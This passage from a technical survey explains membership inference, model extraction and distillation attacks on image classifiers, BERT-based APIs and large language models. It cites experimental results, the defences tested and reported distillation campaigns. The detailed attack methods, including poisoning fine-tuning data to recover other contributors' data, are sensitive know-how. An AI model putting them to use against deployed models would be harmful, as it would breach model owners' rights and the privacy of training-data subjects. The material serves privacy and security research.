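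*Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) reports the reverse test, with shadow models trained on the CIFAR-10 images and target models trained on the ImageNet images. Every individual attack did significantly worse than when the shadow and target data matched. Combining several attacks worked better than using any one alone, so an attacker can recover some of the lost performance without finding better data.

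The example of image A shows why low false-positive rates are sensitive to mismatched data. Non-member models have a mean $\phi$ of 2 for this image, so an attacker who wants a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent should flag it only when $\phi$ exceeds 5.09. If the attacker trains shadow models on unsuitable data and estimates a mean of 1 instead, the threshold drops to 4.09 and the real false-positive rate is 1.8 percent, 18 times the intended rate. The same mistake raises an intended rate of 20 percent to 56 percent, which is less than three times as high.

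Published results may understate this problem. A researcher who knows which records are members can choose the threshold that gives a false-positive rate of exactly 0.1 percent, while a real attacker has to choose it using the shadow models.

*Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) replaces ordinary shadow models with "imitative" ones and reports that these predict the target's confidence more accurately, for both members and non-members. Shadow models need not match the target's training setup exactly. When Carlini and colleagues attacked a ResNet-34 using shadow models with a smaller or larger architecture from the same family, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent fell only from 5 to 4 percent.

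### Attacks that transfer between unrelated datasets

Salem and colleagues (2018), in *ML-Leaks*, used shadow data unrelated to the target's task. They trained a single shadow model and gave the attack model only the three highest probabilities in each answer, sorted by size. Because this input doesn't include class labels, the shadow model and the target can have completely different classes. The table compares matched and unrelated shadow data.

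| Target's training data | Shadow data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of faces | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| News texts | News texts | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| News texts | Purchases, 10 classes | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Purchases, 100 classes (Google) | Same source | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Purchases, 100 classes (Google) | Locations | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Locations (Google) | Same source | 0.89 | 0.86 |
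| Locations (Google) | Purchases, 100 classes | 0.87 | 0.82 |

"Google" marks models trained on Google's service. Unrelated data worked as well as matched data in the first comparison and better in the second, but reduced precision by 2 to 10 percentage points in the other two. Transfer did not work for every pair of datasets. When Salem and colleagues plotted the highest probabilities for handwritten digits and for purchases with ten classes, members and non-members did not form clear groups, and an attack trained on one dataset failed on the other.

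The transferred attack and LiRA use different information, so these results don't contradict the tests of LiRA. The transferred attack relies only on the general pattern of a model's answers to its training records. That pattern was easy to find in the CIFAR-100 target, which was 78 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones. LiRA estimates what the answer to one particular record should be, which requires shadow models trained on similar records.

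The measures differ too. A precision of 0.95 with a recall of 0.95 implies a false-positive rate of 5 percent, 50 times the 0.1 percent rate that Carlini and colleagues use to compare attacks. The transfer results therefore show that an attacker without similar data can do well on average, but not that this attacker can identify any individual member with near certainty.

### When the attacker has no examples of a class

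An auditor who wants to know whether a model's training data included child sexual abuse material can't legally collect such material to train shadow models. Thaker, Kale and colleagues studied this situation with ordinary images in *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025). They grouped CIFAR-100 into 20 broad classes and trained the target model on half the images. The attacker had the other half, except for one class, and had to determine which images from that class were in the training data.

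At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, LiRA found on average 1.4 percent of the members, compared with 1 percent for guessing. A shadow model trained without examples of a class gives that class a probability near zero. Almost any confidence in that class from the target model then looks like a sign of membership, so the attacker gets many false positives.

RMIA, a newer attack by Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, has the same weakness. It also compares the target's answer with those of shadow models, and it uses additional examples from the attacker's data to score each record. Thaker and colleagues gave RMIA an advantage by including the missing class in those examples, but it still often did worse than LiRA because its scoring exaggerated the target's confidence in that class.

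A third attack, quantile regression, did better and found 3.8 percent of the members. The attacker queries the target model with images it was not trained on and records the lead of the top class over the second, without using shadow models. A separate network then learns to predict, from an image alone, the lead that only 1 percent of similar non-members would exceed. If the target's lead on a tested image exceeds that prediction, the attacker labels the image a member. The network can learn, for instance, that cluttered pictures usually get small leads, and apply this to a class it has never seen.

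Thaker and colleagues also varied how much ImageNet data this attacker had. With about 400 images from each of the 1,000 classes, the attack found 9.0 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. They then removed between 100 and 900 classes from the attacker's data and tested only the missing classes. The attack found about 3.8 percent of members however many classes they removed. Having data from 900 other classes instead of 100 therefore did not help the attacker find members of the missing ones.

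With only ten images from each class, the attack found 3.9 percent of members, so having the right classes was not enough either. This figure is only loosely comparable to the 3.8 percent because it covers all the classes, not just the missing ones.

LiRA might have done somewhat better with more shadow models, since the researchers trained 16 and Carlini and colleagues found improvements up to about 64. But the attacker still would not learn anything about a class that is missing from all the shadow models' training data.

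### Overfitting

The target can matter more than the attacker's data. Shokri and colleagues attacked models from Google's service on nine tasks, always using shadow data from the same source as the target's training data. Their attacks ranged from no better than guessing to almost always right.

A model is overfitted if it does much better on its training data than on new data from the same source. An attacker could exploit this with a very simple rule, which is to call a record a member whenever the model labels it correctly. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the precision of that rule is

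$$\frac{\text{training accuracy}}{\text{training accuracy}+\text{test accuracy}}.$$

The last column of the table gives this value for comparison.

| Task | Classes | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack's precision | Precision of the simple rule (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.503 | 0.50 |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 0.984 | 0.928 | 0.517 | 0.51 |
| Purchases | 2 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.505 | 0.50 |
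| Purchases | 10 | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.550 | 0.54 |
| Purchases | 20 | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.590 | 0.56 |
| Purchases | 50 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.860 | 0.59 |
| Purchases | 100 | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.935 | 0.60 |
| Locations | 30 | 1.000 | 0.673 | 0.678 | 0.60 |
| Hospital stays | 100 | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.657 | 0.56 |

On the purchase records, precision rose from 0.505 with two classes to 0.935 with 100, as the gap between training and test accuracy grew from 1.5 to 34 percentage points. This increase is far larger than the drop in precision caused by 20 percent noise in the location data. Even perfectly matched shadow data help little if the target model responds the same way to members and non-members.

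But the gap can't explain the whole range. With up to 20 classes, the attack was barely better than the simple rule. With 50 or 100 classes, it was far better, although the gap had grown only moderately. Shokri and colleagues suggest that a model with more classes has to store more information about its training data, and that its longer lists of probabilities give the attacker more information. The models with more classes also had fewer training records per class, which may have contributed. The location model was about as overfitted as the purchase model with 100 classes, yet the attack's precision on it was only 0.678.

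The type of model also affects how well the attack works. On the purchase task with 100 classes, a model from Amazon's service had a test accuracy of 50 percent and Google's model had 66 percent, while both were almost perfect on the training data. The Amazon model was therefore more overfitted, but the attack was less precise against it, with a median precision across the classes of 0.84, compared with 0.94 against Google's.

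A model's owner can reduce overfitting with regularization, a standard method that penalizes large weights during training. When Shokri and colleagues tried this in a separate experiment on purchase data, a suitable penalty lowered the attack's accuracy from 92 to 77 percent and raised the model's test accuracy from 66 to 72 percent. A penalty ten times as strong lowered the attack's accuracy to 53 percent, but it also lowered the model's test accuracy to 63 percent.

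### Which records a model memorizes

The gap between training and test accuracy is an average over all records, but an attacker may care about only one. Carlini and colleagues found that, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, LiRA could identify 100 times as many members in some CIFAR-10 models as in others with the same gap. More accurate models were generally easier to attack.

A model has memorized a record, in the sense that matters here, if training on that record greatly changes its answer to it. Carlini and colleagues measure this by

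$$d=\frac{|\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}|}{\sigma_{\text{in}}+\sigma_{\text{out}}},$$

which is 1.5 for image A in the earlier example and 0.5 for image B. They added 1,000 unusual images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and compared the scores. Typical CIFAR-10 images scored close to zero. ImageNet photographs of the same classes scored somewhat higher, CIFAR-100 images with random labels higher still, and CIFAR-10 images with random labels highest of all.

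A training record's membership is easier to infer if the record does not resemble the rest of the training data. A classifier recognizes an ordinary photograph of a truck from what it learned about other trucks, but it may predict the label given to a mislabeled photograph only if it has memorized that photograph. An attacker who kept only the inputs most typical of the training distribution would choose the records whose membership is hardest to infer.

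Even when the attacker's data stay the same, membership inference can work much better on some records than on others. Tramèr and colleagues ran LiRA on the 5 percent of CIFAR-10 images that were easiest to attack and the 5 percent that were hardest. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, it found 73 percent of the members in the first group and 0.1 percent in the second, which is no better than guessing.

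An attacker who can contribute to the training set can make an ordinary record behave like an unusual one. When Tramèr and colleagues inserted four mislabeled copies of each hard image, LiRA found 43 percent of the members in the second group. With 16 copies, using the same confidence threshold for every image also found 43 percent of the members among randomly chosen images, so this attacker hardly needed shadow models or the data to train them. But inserting records requires much more access than sending queries.

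### How many queries the attacks need

LiRA needs very few queries because most of the attacker's computation goes into training shadow models. Carlini and colleagues identified 5.6 percent of CIFAR-10 members with one query per image, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Also querying each image's mirror image raised this to 7.5 percent. Querying 18 mirrored and shifted copies raised it to 8.4 percent, and 162 copies also gave 8.4 percent.

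The extra copies help because the target was trained on images altered in the same way. Other extra queries may not help. For example, an earlier attack that sends 100 copies of each image with random noise added did not find more members at low false-positive rates.

LiRA's main burden is computation. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 at about six minutes each, or roughly 26 hours in total, but they used the same models for every image they tested.

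Several other attacks use queries to learn how the target responds to non-members. Quantile regression needs one query per image in the attacker's collection, so the best ImageNet result took about 400,000 queries. Salem and colleagues describe an attacker with no realistic data, who sends random images and uses the answers to set a confidence threshold. They report that one choice of threshold worked well across their datasets. But this attack still applies a single threshold to all records, like the loss-threshold attack that found no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

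Query volume matters more when the target returns only labels. With one query per record, the accuracy of the attack by Shokri and colleagues on purchase data fell from 92 to 66 percent when the target returned only labels. The attack's precision was 0.60 and its recall was 0.99. An attacker would get about the same results by calling every correctly labeled record a member, if the model labels nearly all its training records correctly.

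An attacker can learn more from labels by altering the tested record until the model's predicted label changes, since members tend to need larger changes than non-members. This attack needs no shadow data, but every step of the search requires another query.

*Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) describes a transfer attack. The attacker uses the target model to label a shadow dataset, trains a shadow model on those labels, and measures the tested record's loss on the shadow model. A larger shadow dataset improves the attack but requires more queries. The attack works even when the shadow model's design is very different from the target's, but it assumes that the shadow data come from the same distribution as the target's training data.

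| Attack | Data the attacker needs besides the tested record | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA | Similar data for shadow models | 1 to 18 per tested record |
| Quantile regression | Known non-members, preferably similar | 1 per non-member, plus 1 per tested record |
| Changing the record until its label changes | None | Many per tested record |
| Transfer attack with labels | Similar data for a shadow model | 1 per example in the shadow data |

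In model extraction, an attacker can sometimes make up for poor data by sending more queries, but membership inference does not allow the same substitution. An attacker can avoid needing similar data by sending more queries with altered versions of the tested record. However, Carlini and colleagues left open whether label-only attacks can identify members at low false-positive rates, even though some match the average accuracy of shadow-model attacks.

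### Running the attack on a copy

The transfer attack extracts a substitute model and then runs membership inference on it. Karmakar and Basu took a similar approach in 2023 with Marich, an extraction attack that queries the target with public data that differ from its private training data. Marich favors inputs on which the substitute is uncertain or matches the target poorly, and it builds the substitute from a few thousand queries. Karmakar and Basu reported that membership inference on the substitutes was more than 80 percent accurate.

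This supports the claim that a copy can preserve some information about membership even if the attacker's queries come from another source. But the comparison is only between rules for choosing queries from public data, so it doesn't show how much in-distribution queries would have helped. Average accuracy also doesn't show whether the attacker could identify any particular member with confidence. If memorizing an unusual record changes the target's output on that record and almost no others, an attacker who never queries anything like it probably won't reproduce the change in the copy.

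### Knowing only a similar record

So far the attacker has always had the exact record being tested. Tramèr and colleagues also tested an attacker who has only a similar image. They used CLIP, a network that represents images by their content, to pair each CIFAR-10 training image with its nearest neighbor. The paired images often showed the same object from different angles or at different scales.

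Half of the target models had trained on the first image of a pair, and none had trained on the second. The attacker had only the second image, trained half of the shadow models on it, queried the target with it, and used the output to guess whether the first image had been in the training set. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the true-positive rate fell by a factor of less than 1.6 compared with an attacker who knew the exact image. LiRA found 7 percent of the members in the main experiment, so if this attack began from a similar rate, it would still find more than 4 percent.

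Membership inference can therefore work when the tested record only closely resembles a training record, at least when the two images show nearly the same thing. LiRA may also flag a photograph that was never used in training if the model trained on another photograph of the same object. For a patient with several X-rays at the same hospital, that mistake could reveal as much about the patient as a correct answer.

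## Does the pattern hold for language models?

Queries unlike the training data might work better against a language model than against an image classifier. A random string of English words still consists of words that appear in the language model's training data, whereas a grid of random pixels resembles none of an image classifier's training images. The owners of language models also often start from public pretrained networks, which an attacker can download too.

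### Copying text classifiers with meaningless queries

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied models built on BERT, a network that has learned general features of language from a large collection of text. The owner of such a model adds a small output layer to BERT and continues training on examples of one task, a step known as fine-tuning. The attacker fine-tuned the same public network on the target's answers. They tested four tasks:

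- SST-2: decide whether a sentence is positive or negative.
- MNLI: decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.
- SQuAD: find the answer to a question in a paragraph.
- BoolQ: answer a yes-or-no question about a paragraph.

The attacker sent either words drawn at random from Wikipedia's vocabulary or real Wikipedia text. Three of the tasks need two related texts, so the attacker made the second from the first. For MNLI, the second sentence was a copy of the first with three words replaced. For the question tasks, the attacker picked words from the paragraph, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark. So even with random queries, the attacker used some knowledge of the task's format, but no examples from the task.

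The table shows accuracy in percent when the attacker sent as many queries as the target had training examples. For SQuAD, it shows the F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Target | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
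| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | failed | 66.8 |

Random words worked far better than random pixels, which gave Truong and colleagues a CIFAR-10 copy no more accurate than guessing. The exception was BoolQ, where the random-word copy never learned the task and the Wikipedia copy was less than five points more accurate than always giving the more common answer. Sending 50 times as many Wikipedia queries raised the Wikipedia copy's accuracy to 72.7 percent, at a cost of about $516.

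Hiding the probabilities hardly protected these models. When the target returned only labels, the copies of the three classifiers made with Wikipedia text lost less than one point of accuracy. In the experiments by Atli and colleagues, the copy of the bird classifier lost 37 points. The text tasks have only two or three classes, so returning only the label hides much less information than it does for the bird classifier.

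### What a real example is worth

Krishna and colleagues also trained BERT on parts of the owner's labeled data and varied the attacker's query budget up to ten times the size of the training set. Interpolating between their results, as for the CINIC-10 images, gives a rough estimate of how many queries an attacker needs to match the accuracy of a model trained on 10 percent of the labeled data.

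| Task | Real examples (10 percent) | Wikipedia queries | Random-word queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6,700 | 12,000 | 110,000 |
| SQuAD | 8,800 | 48,000 | 350,000 |
| MNLI | 39,000 | more than 3.9 million | more than 3.9 million |

One real SQuAD example was worth five or six Wikipedia queries or about 40 random ones. The SST-2 estimates are less reliable because they depend on differences of a few tenths of a point. The models in the second column learned from true labels instead of a target's answers, but Shafran and colleagues found that this makes little difference for in-distribution data.

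For MNLI, adding Wikipedia queries never raised accuracy to the level reached with real examples. Accuracy peaked at 79.7 percent with about 2 million queries, while a model trained on 39,000 real examples reached 81.9 percent. This is probably because the attacker made every sentence pair the same way, by replacing three random words in a sentence. That rarely produces a sentence that follows from the first by a chain of reasoning, so another million pairs would have the same defect.

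Shafran and colleagues attacked an MNLI model with its own training data. The target, a smaller version of BERT, was 83.64 percent accurate. The copy reached 81.94 percent accuracy with half of the training examples and 77.85 percent with a tenth of them. Krishna and colleagues attacked a target of the same size with ten times as many queries, all from Wikipedia, and their copies reached only about 76 percent. So similar data are still much better per query, even though dissimilar data are more useful for text than for images.

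### What pretraining contributes

Krishna and colleagues tested how much pretraining helps the attacker by using other networks as the substitute model on SQuAD. XLNet is a stronger pretrained network than BERT. QANet has no such pretraining, although one version starts with pretrained word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of individual words. The table gives F1 scores.

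| Substitute | SQuAD data | Wikipedia | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 92.8 | 89.2 | 80.9 |
| BERT | 90.6 | 86.1 | 79.1 |
| QANet with word vectors | 79.5 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| QANet without word vectors | 70.3 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

Switching from SQuAD data to Wikipedia queries lowered BERT's score by 4.5 points and the score of QANet with word vectors by about 21 points. The BERT and XLNet scores in the "SQuAD data" column come from training on the true answers, while QANet was trained on the target's answers. This hardly affects the comparison, because QANet did equally well with either set of answers.

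A pretrained substitute already represents what words mean and how they fit together, so it mainly has to learn how the target maps this information to answers. Suppose a random string of words contains "dreadful" and the target leans toward "negative". A pretrained substitute that learns this link will probably also treat "awful" as negative, because it represents the two words similarly. A network without pretraining has to learn each word separately. It also has to learn how words combine into sentences, which it can't do from random strings.

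This would also explain why the copies matched their targets more closely on real questions than on new queries of the kind they had trained on. The Wikipedia copy agreed with its target at 86.6 F1 on real SQuAD questions but at 59.2 F1 on new Wikipedia queries. By contrast, substitutes trained on generated images agreed with their targets almost perfectly on new generated images and much less on real ones.

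The target's answers to meaningless questions depend partly on chance. Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD models that differed only in their random starting values. Their answers agreed at 90.4 F1 on new real questions, 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random ones. Queries on which the five models agreed produced much better copies than the same number of randomly chosen queries. An attacker with only one target can't measure this agreement directly, but could perhaps estimate it by training several substitutes.

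The high-agreement queries still did not make sense to people. When three annotators answered some of the queries on which all five models agreed, they gave the models' exact answer only 22 or 23 percent of the time. They answered real questions correctly 77 percent of the time. A query can therefore be useful for extraction even if people see no resemblance between it and a real question.

### False answers and refusals

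Shafran and colleagues also ran their experiment on MNLI, giving false answers to low-confidence queries. The false answers hurt attackers who sent Wikipedia text or random words less than they had hurt attackers of image models. The researchers attribute this to the many common words that appear in both the queries and the training data, which often make the model confident enough to return its real answers. Random letters, which rarely form words, behaved more like random images.

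A stricter threshold would stop more of these queries, but honest users would also get more false answers. With a threshold of 90 percent and a softmax temperature of 2, the MNLI model gave false answers to 33 percent of honest queries, and its accuracy fell from 83.6 to 72.8 percent. The CIFAR-10 model gave false answers to 16 percent of honest queries.

An owner can recognize these queries better with a trained detector than by confidence, which is a poor signal. Krishna and colleagues trained a detector on the target's class scores and internal representations, and it distinguished real inputs from both kinds of fake query about 99 percent of the time. They warn that an attacker could design queries to fool such a detector, and that the owner might block honest users who make unusual requests.

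An attacker also learns less from a target that can mark questions as unanswerable. In a later version of SQuAD, a third of the questions have no answer in the paragraph, and the target learns to mark them as unanswerable. It did so for 97 percent of the random queries and 79 percent of the Wikipedia queries. On answerable questions, the target's F1 score was 82.1, compared with 67.6 for the Wikipedia copy and 26.6 for the random-word copy. An attacker can discard the unanswerable queries, but would then need about 36 random queries, or about five Wikipedia queries, for each answer.

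### Copying large language models from their answers

It is less clear what "similar data" means for a large generative model such as Claude or GPT. The model learns first from a large collection of text and then from examples of good answers, and users ask it for help with code, letters and much else. An attacker usually wants to copy some of the model's skills, so prompts that resemble the copy's intended tasks are probably more useful than random samples of the training text.

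Developers' accounts suggest that their competitors choose prompts this way and send a great many of them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training their own models on answers from its model Claude. It reported over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 13 million by MiniMax. According to Anthropic, the prompts were highly repetitive and concentrated on a few valuable skills, especially coding, using software tools and multi-step reasoning. Some asked Claude to grade answers, which produces another kind of training data.

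Later claims involve even larger numbers. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* reports Anthropic's allegation that Alibaba collected 28.8 million conversations. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) over millions of exchanges.

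Some of the prompts may come from real users. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Anthropic claims that Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests in ten days. These requests would be excellent training data because they come from the people the copy is supposed to serve. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes companies buying logs of other people's conversations with the models. A buyer gets realistic prompts and the target's answers without querying the target.

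These are accusations, mostly from companies with a commercial interest in the matter, and Moonshot has denied that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Even if the reported volumes are right, they don't show how much each exchange improved a copy. A developer may also discard much of what it collects. A letter from OpenAI, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, describes pipelines that combine generated data with large-scale data cleaning and further training on preferences between answers.

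Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, states that a copy's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the attacker obtains and partly on computing power. The content of each output matters too. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal study comparing student models trained on a model's exact reasoning with ones trained only on what users normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the exact reasoning usually gave better results at first, but after further training it helped only when the student could use the most computation tested. This resembles the comparison between probabilities and labels for a classifier, and it does not test the choice of prompts.

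### Prompts and budgets in a controlled test

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six attacks under the same conditions. The target was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the substitute was a Llama model with 8 billion. In the main comparison, each attacker sent 1,000 queries.

Two of the attacks, SeqKD and QEDKS, train the substitute directly on the target's answers but obtain their prompts differently. SeqKD takes them from a shared pool of ordinary chat requests and questions from 11 other datasets. The pool includes questions from the same sources as five of the six tests, but not the test questions themselves. QEDKS starts with seed prompts and expands them with templates and follow-up questions. The table gives the substitutes' accuracy in percent.

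| Test | Same source in the pool? | SeqKD | QEDKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | yes | 51.9 | 50.3 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | yes | 72.2 | 66.8 |
| MMLU (many school and university subjects) | yes | 58.6 | 58.5 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | yes | 67.3 | 61.0 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | yes | 84.8 | 84.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | no | 31.8 | 33.9 |

SeqKD did better than QEDKS on all five tests with a source in the pool and worse on the sixth. This is only weak evidence that task-matched prompts help, because several differences are small, only one test has no source in the pool, and the seed prompts for QEDKS may come from some of the same sources. The two copies had similar average accuracies, 61.1 and 59.1 percent.

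Liu and colleagues measured fidelity as the similarity between the copy's text and the target's, since two long answers rarely match word for word. QEDKS had the highest fidelity of the six attacks, despite its lower accuracy. Model Leeching was almost as accurate as SeqKD but had the lowest fidelity, probably because it keeps only the extracted answer from each response. The distinction between accuracy and fidelity therefore matters for generative models too.

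More queries did not reliably improve the attacks. Liu and colleagues repeated four of them with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. SeqKD's accuracy stayed about the same, while its fidelity fell sharply at 10,000. QEDKS lost accuracy but not fidelity. They conclude that the effect of more queries depends on how the attacker chooses prompts and trains on the answers.

Volume may matter more for large language models than this result suggests. The substitute could already follow instructions before the attack, so it could probably do much of what the tests required and had less to gain. The 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax are also 1,300 times the largest budget tested.

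Prompts that resemble ordinary use also help an attacker avoid detection. Two detectors recognized the templates and follow-up questions in QEDKS but largely could not distinguish the SeqKD queries from normal traffic.

A brief search found no experiment that compares copies of the same large language model made with equal numbers of task-matched and generic prompts, although one may well exist. The developers' reports don't show how much of a copy's quality comes from using task-matched prompts and how much from sending millions of queries, because the accused companies allegedly did both.

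### Membership tests that detect the date

To evaluate a membership test on a language model, researchers need texts that were in its training data and texts that were not. For many models they have had to guess, for example by using old Wikipedia articles as members and articles written after the model's training as non-members.

An attacker can then separate many of the texts by when they were written, without querying the model. Suppose 40 percent of the non-members mention an event from after the training cutoff, and no member does. An attacker who ranks those texts as the least likely members and guesses about the rest achieves an AUROC of 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing about every text.

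*SoK* (2024) checked six datasets used to evaluate membership inference, ranging from books to research papers. It found strong differences between the supposed members and non-members in all six, using a classifier based only on which words occurred in each text, without querying a language model. This cast doubt on much of the field, because researchers had proposed more than ten new attacks in a few months and mostly tested them on such data.

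*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) lists two problems that can remain after the dates are matched. A researcher who tries to recreate the sampling of the training data may change the procedure slightly, and an attacker can exploit the difference. Two collections can also be hard to tell apart on average even though a few unusual texts are easy to assign to one or the other.

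Unusual texts are a particular problem for anyone who follows the advice to report results at low false-positive rates. Suppose 5 percent of the members contain a formatting mark that no non-member has, and the texts are otherwise alike. An attack that looks for the mark has an AUROC of only 52.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, but it finds 5 percent of the members with no false positives. Guessing finds 0.1 percent of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

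The problem persisted at the end of 2025. *FiMMIA* (2025) tested recent text and image benchmarks with simple classifiers that did not use the target model. Most of the benchmarks had severe shifts, and only the image collection LAION-MI was mostly unaffected. *FiMMIA* used random splits for its own experiments instead.

*CheckMIABench* (2026) gets random splits from the order of a model's training data. Developers cut their text into pieces of equal length, remove duplicates and shuffle the pieces before training. If they save a copy of the model partway through, the pieces used before that point are members for the saved copy and the later pieces are non-members. Because the order is random, both groups come from the same distribution. The benchmark also includes blind attacks as a check. This method requires the saved copies and a record of the training order, so outsiders can't use it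 on most commercial models.

Membership inference on large language models is hard without such shifts. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two possible reasons. Developers train on huge datasets and often go through them only once, so a single text may have little effect on the model. Members and non-members also share text. A news article outside the training data may quote a speech that appeared there hundreds of times, and the model will then assign high probability to much of the article.

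The first reason fits the finding that membership inference usually works better on overfitted models. The second makes membership less meaningful for text. If most of an article's sentences were in the training data but the article was not, a strict membership test counts the article as a non-member, even though the model may be able to repeat large parts of it. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* therefore recommends extending the test to leakage that people care about, such as a model revealing personal information.

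### Recovering training text

An attacker doesn't need a substitute model to recover training text from a language model, and a single successful response is enough to expose a passage.

The number of queries matters here in a way that it doesn't for an ordinary classifier. A classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same input, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce many different completions. If each completion has a probability $p$ of reproducing a certain passage, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ completions is

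$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a passage has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each completion, the chance that it appears at least once is about 10 percent after 100 completions and 63 percent after 1,000. For a passage with a 1 in 100,000 chance per completion, it is only 1 percent after 1,000. An attacker who keeps sampling will therefore collect the well-memorized passages much sooner than the others.

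*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that an attacker can recover more fine-tuning data by requesting more completions. The attacker had contributed 100 poisoned examples to the data used to fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and recovered some of the other contributors' data by requesting completions on a range of topics. The standard attack used an average of 100 completions per topic. With 1,000 per topic, the attacker recovered 19.3 percent of the original fine-tuning instructions almost word for word. An attacker who can only send queries should expect to recover less, because this attacker had also tampered with the training data.

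Prompts that resemble the training text should also help. A language model learns to predict what comes next, so the opening of a memorized document ought to make the rest of it more likely than an unrelated prompt would. A better prompt therefore raises $p$ in the formula. Raising a passage's probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 would cut the number of completions an attacker needs for an even chance of seeing it by about 99 percent. But an attacker who can supply the opening of a training document already has some of the original data.
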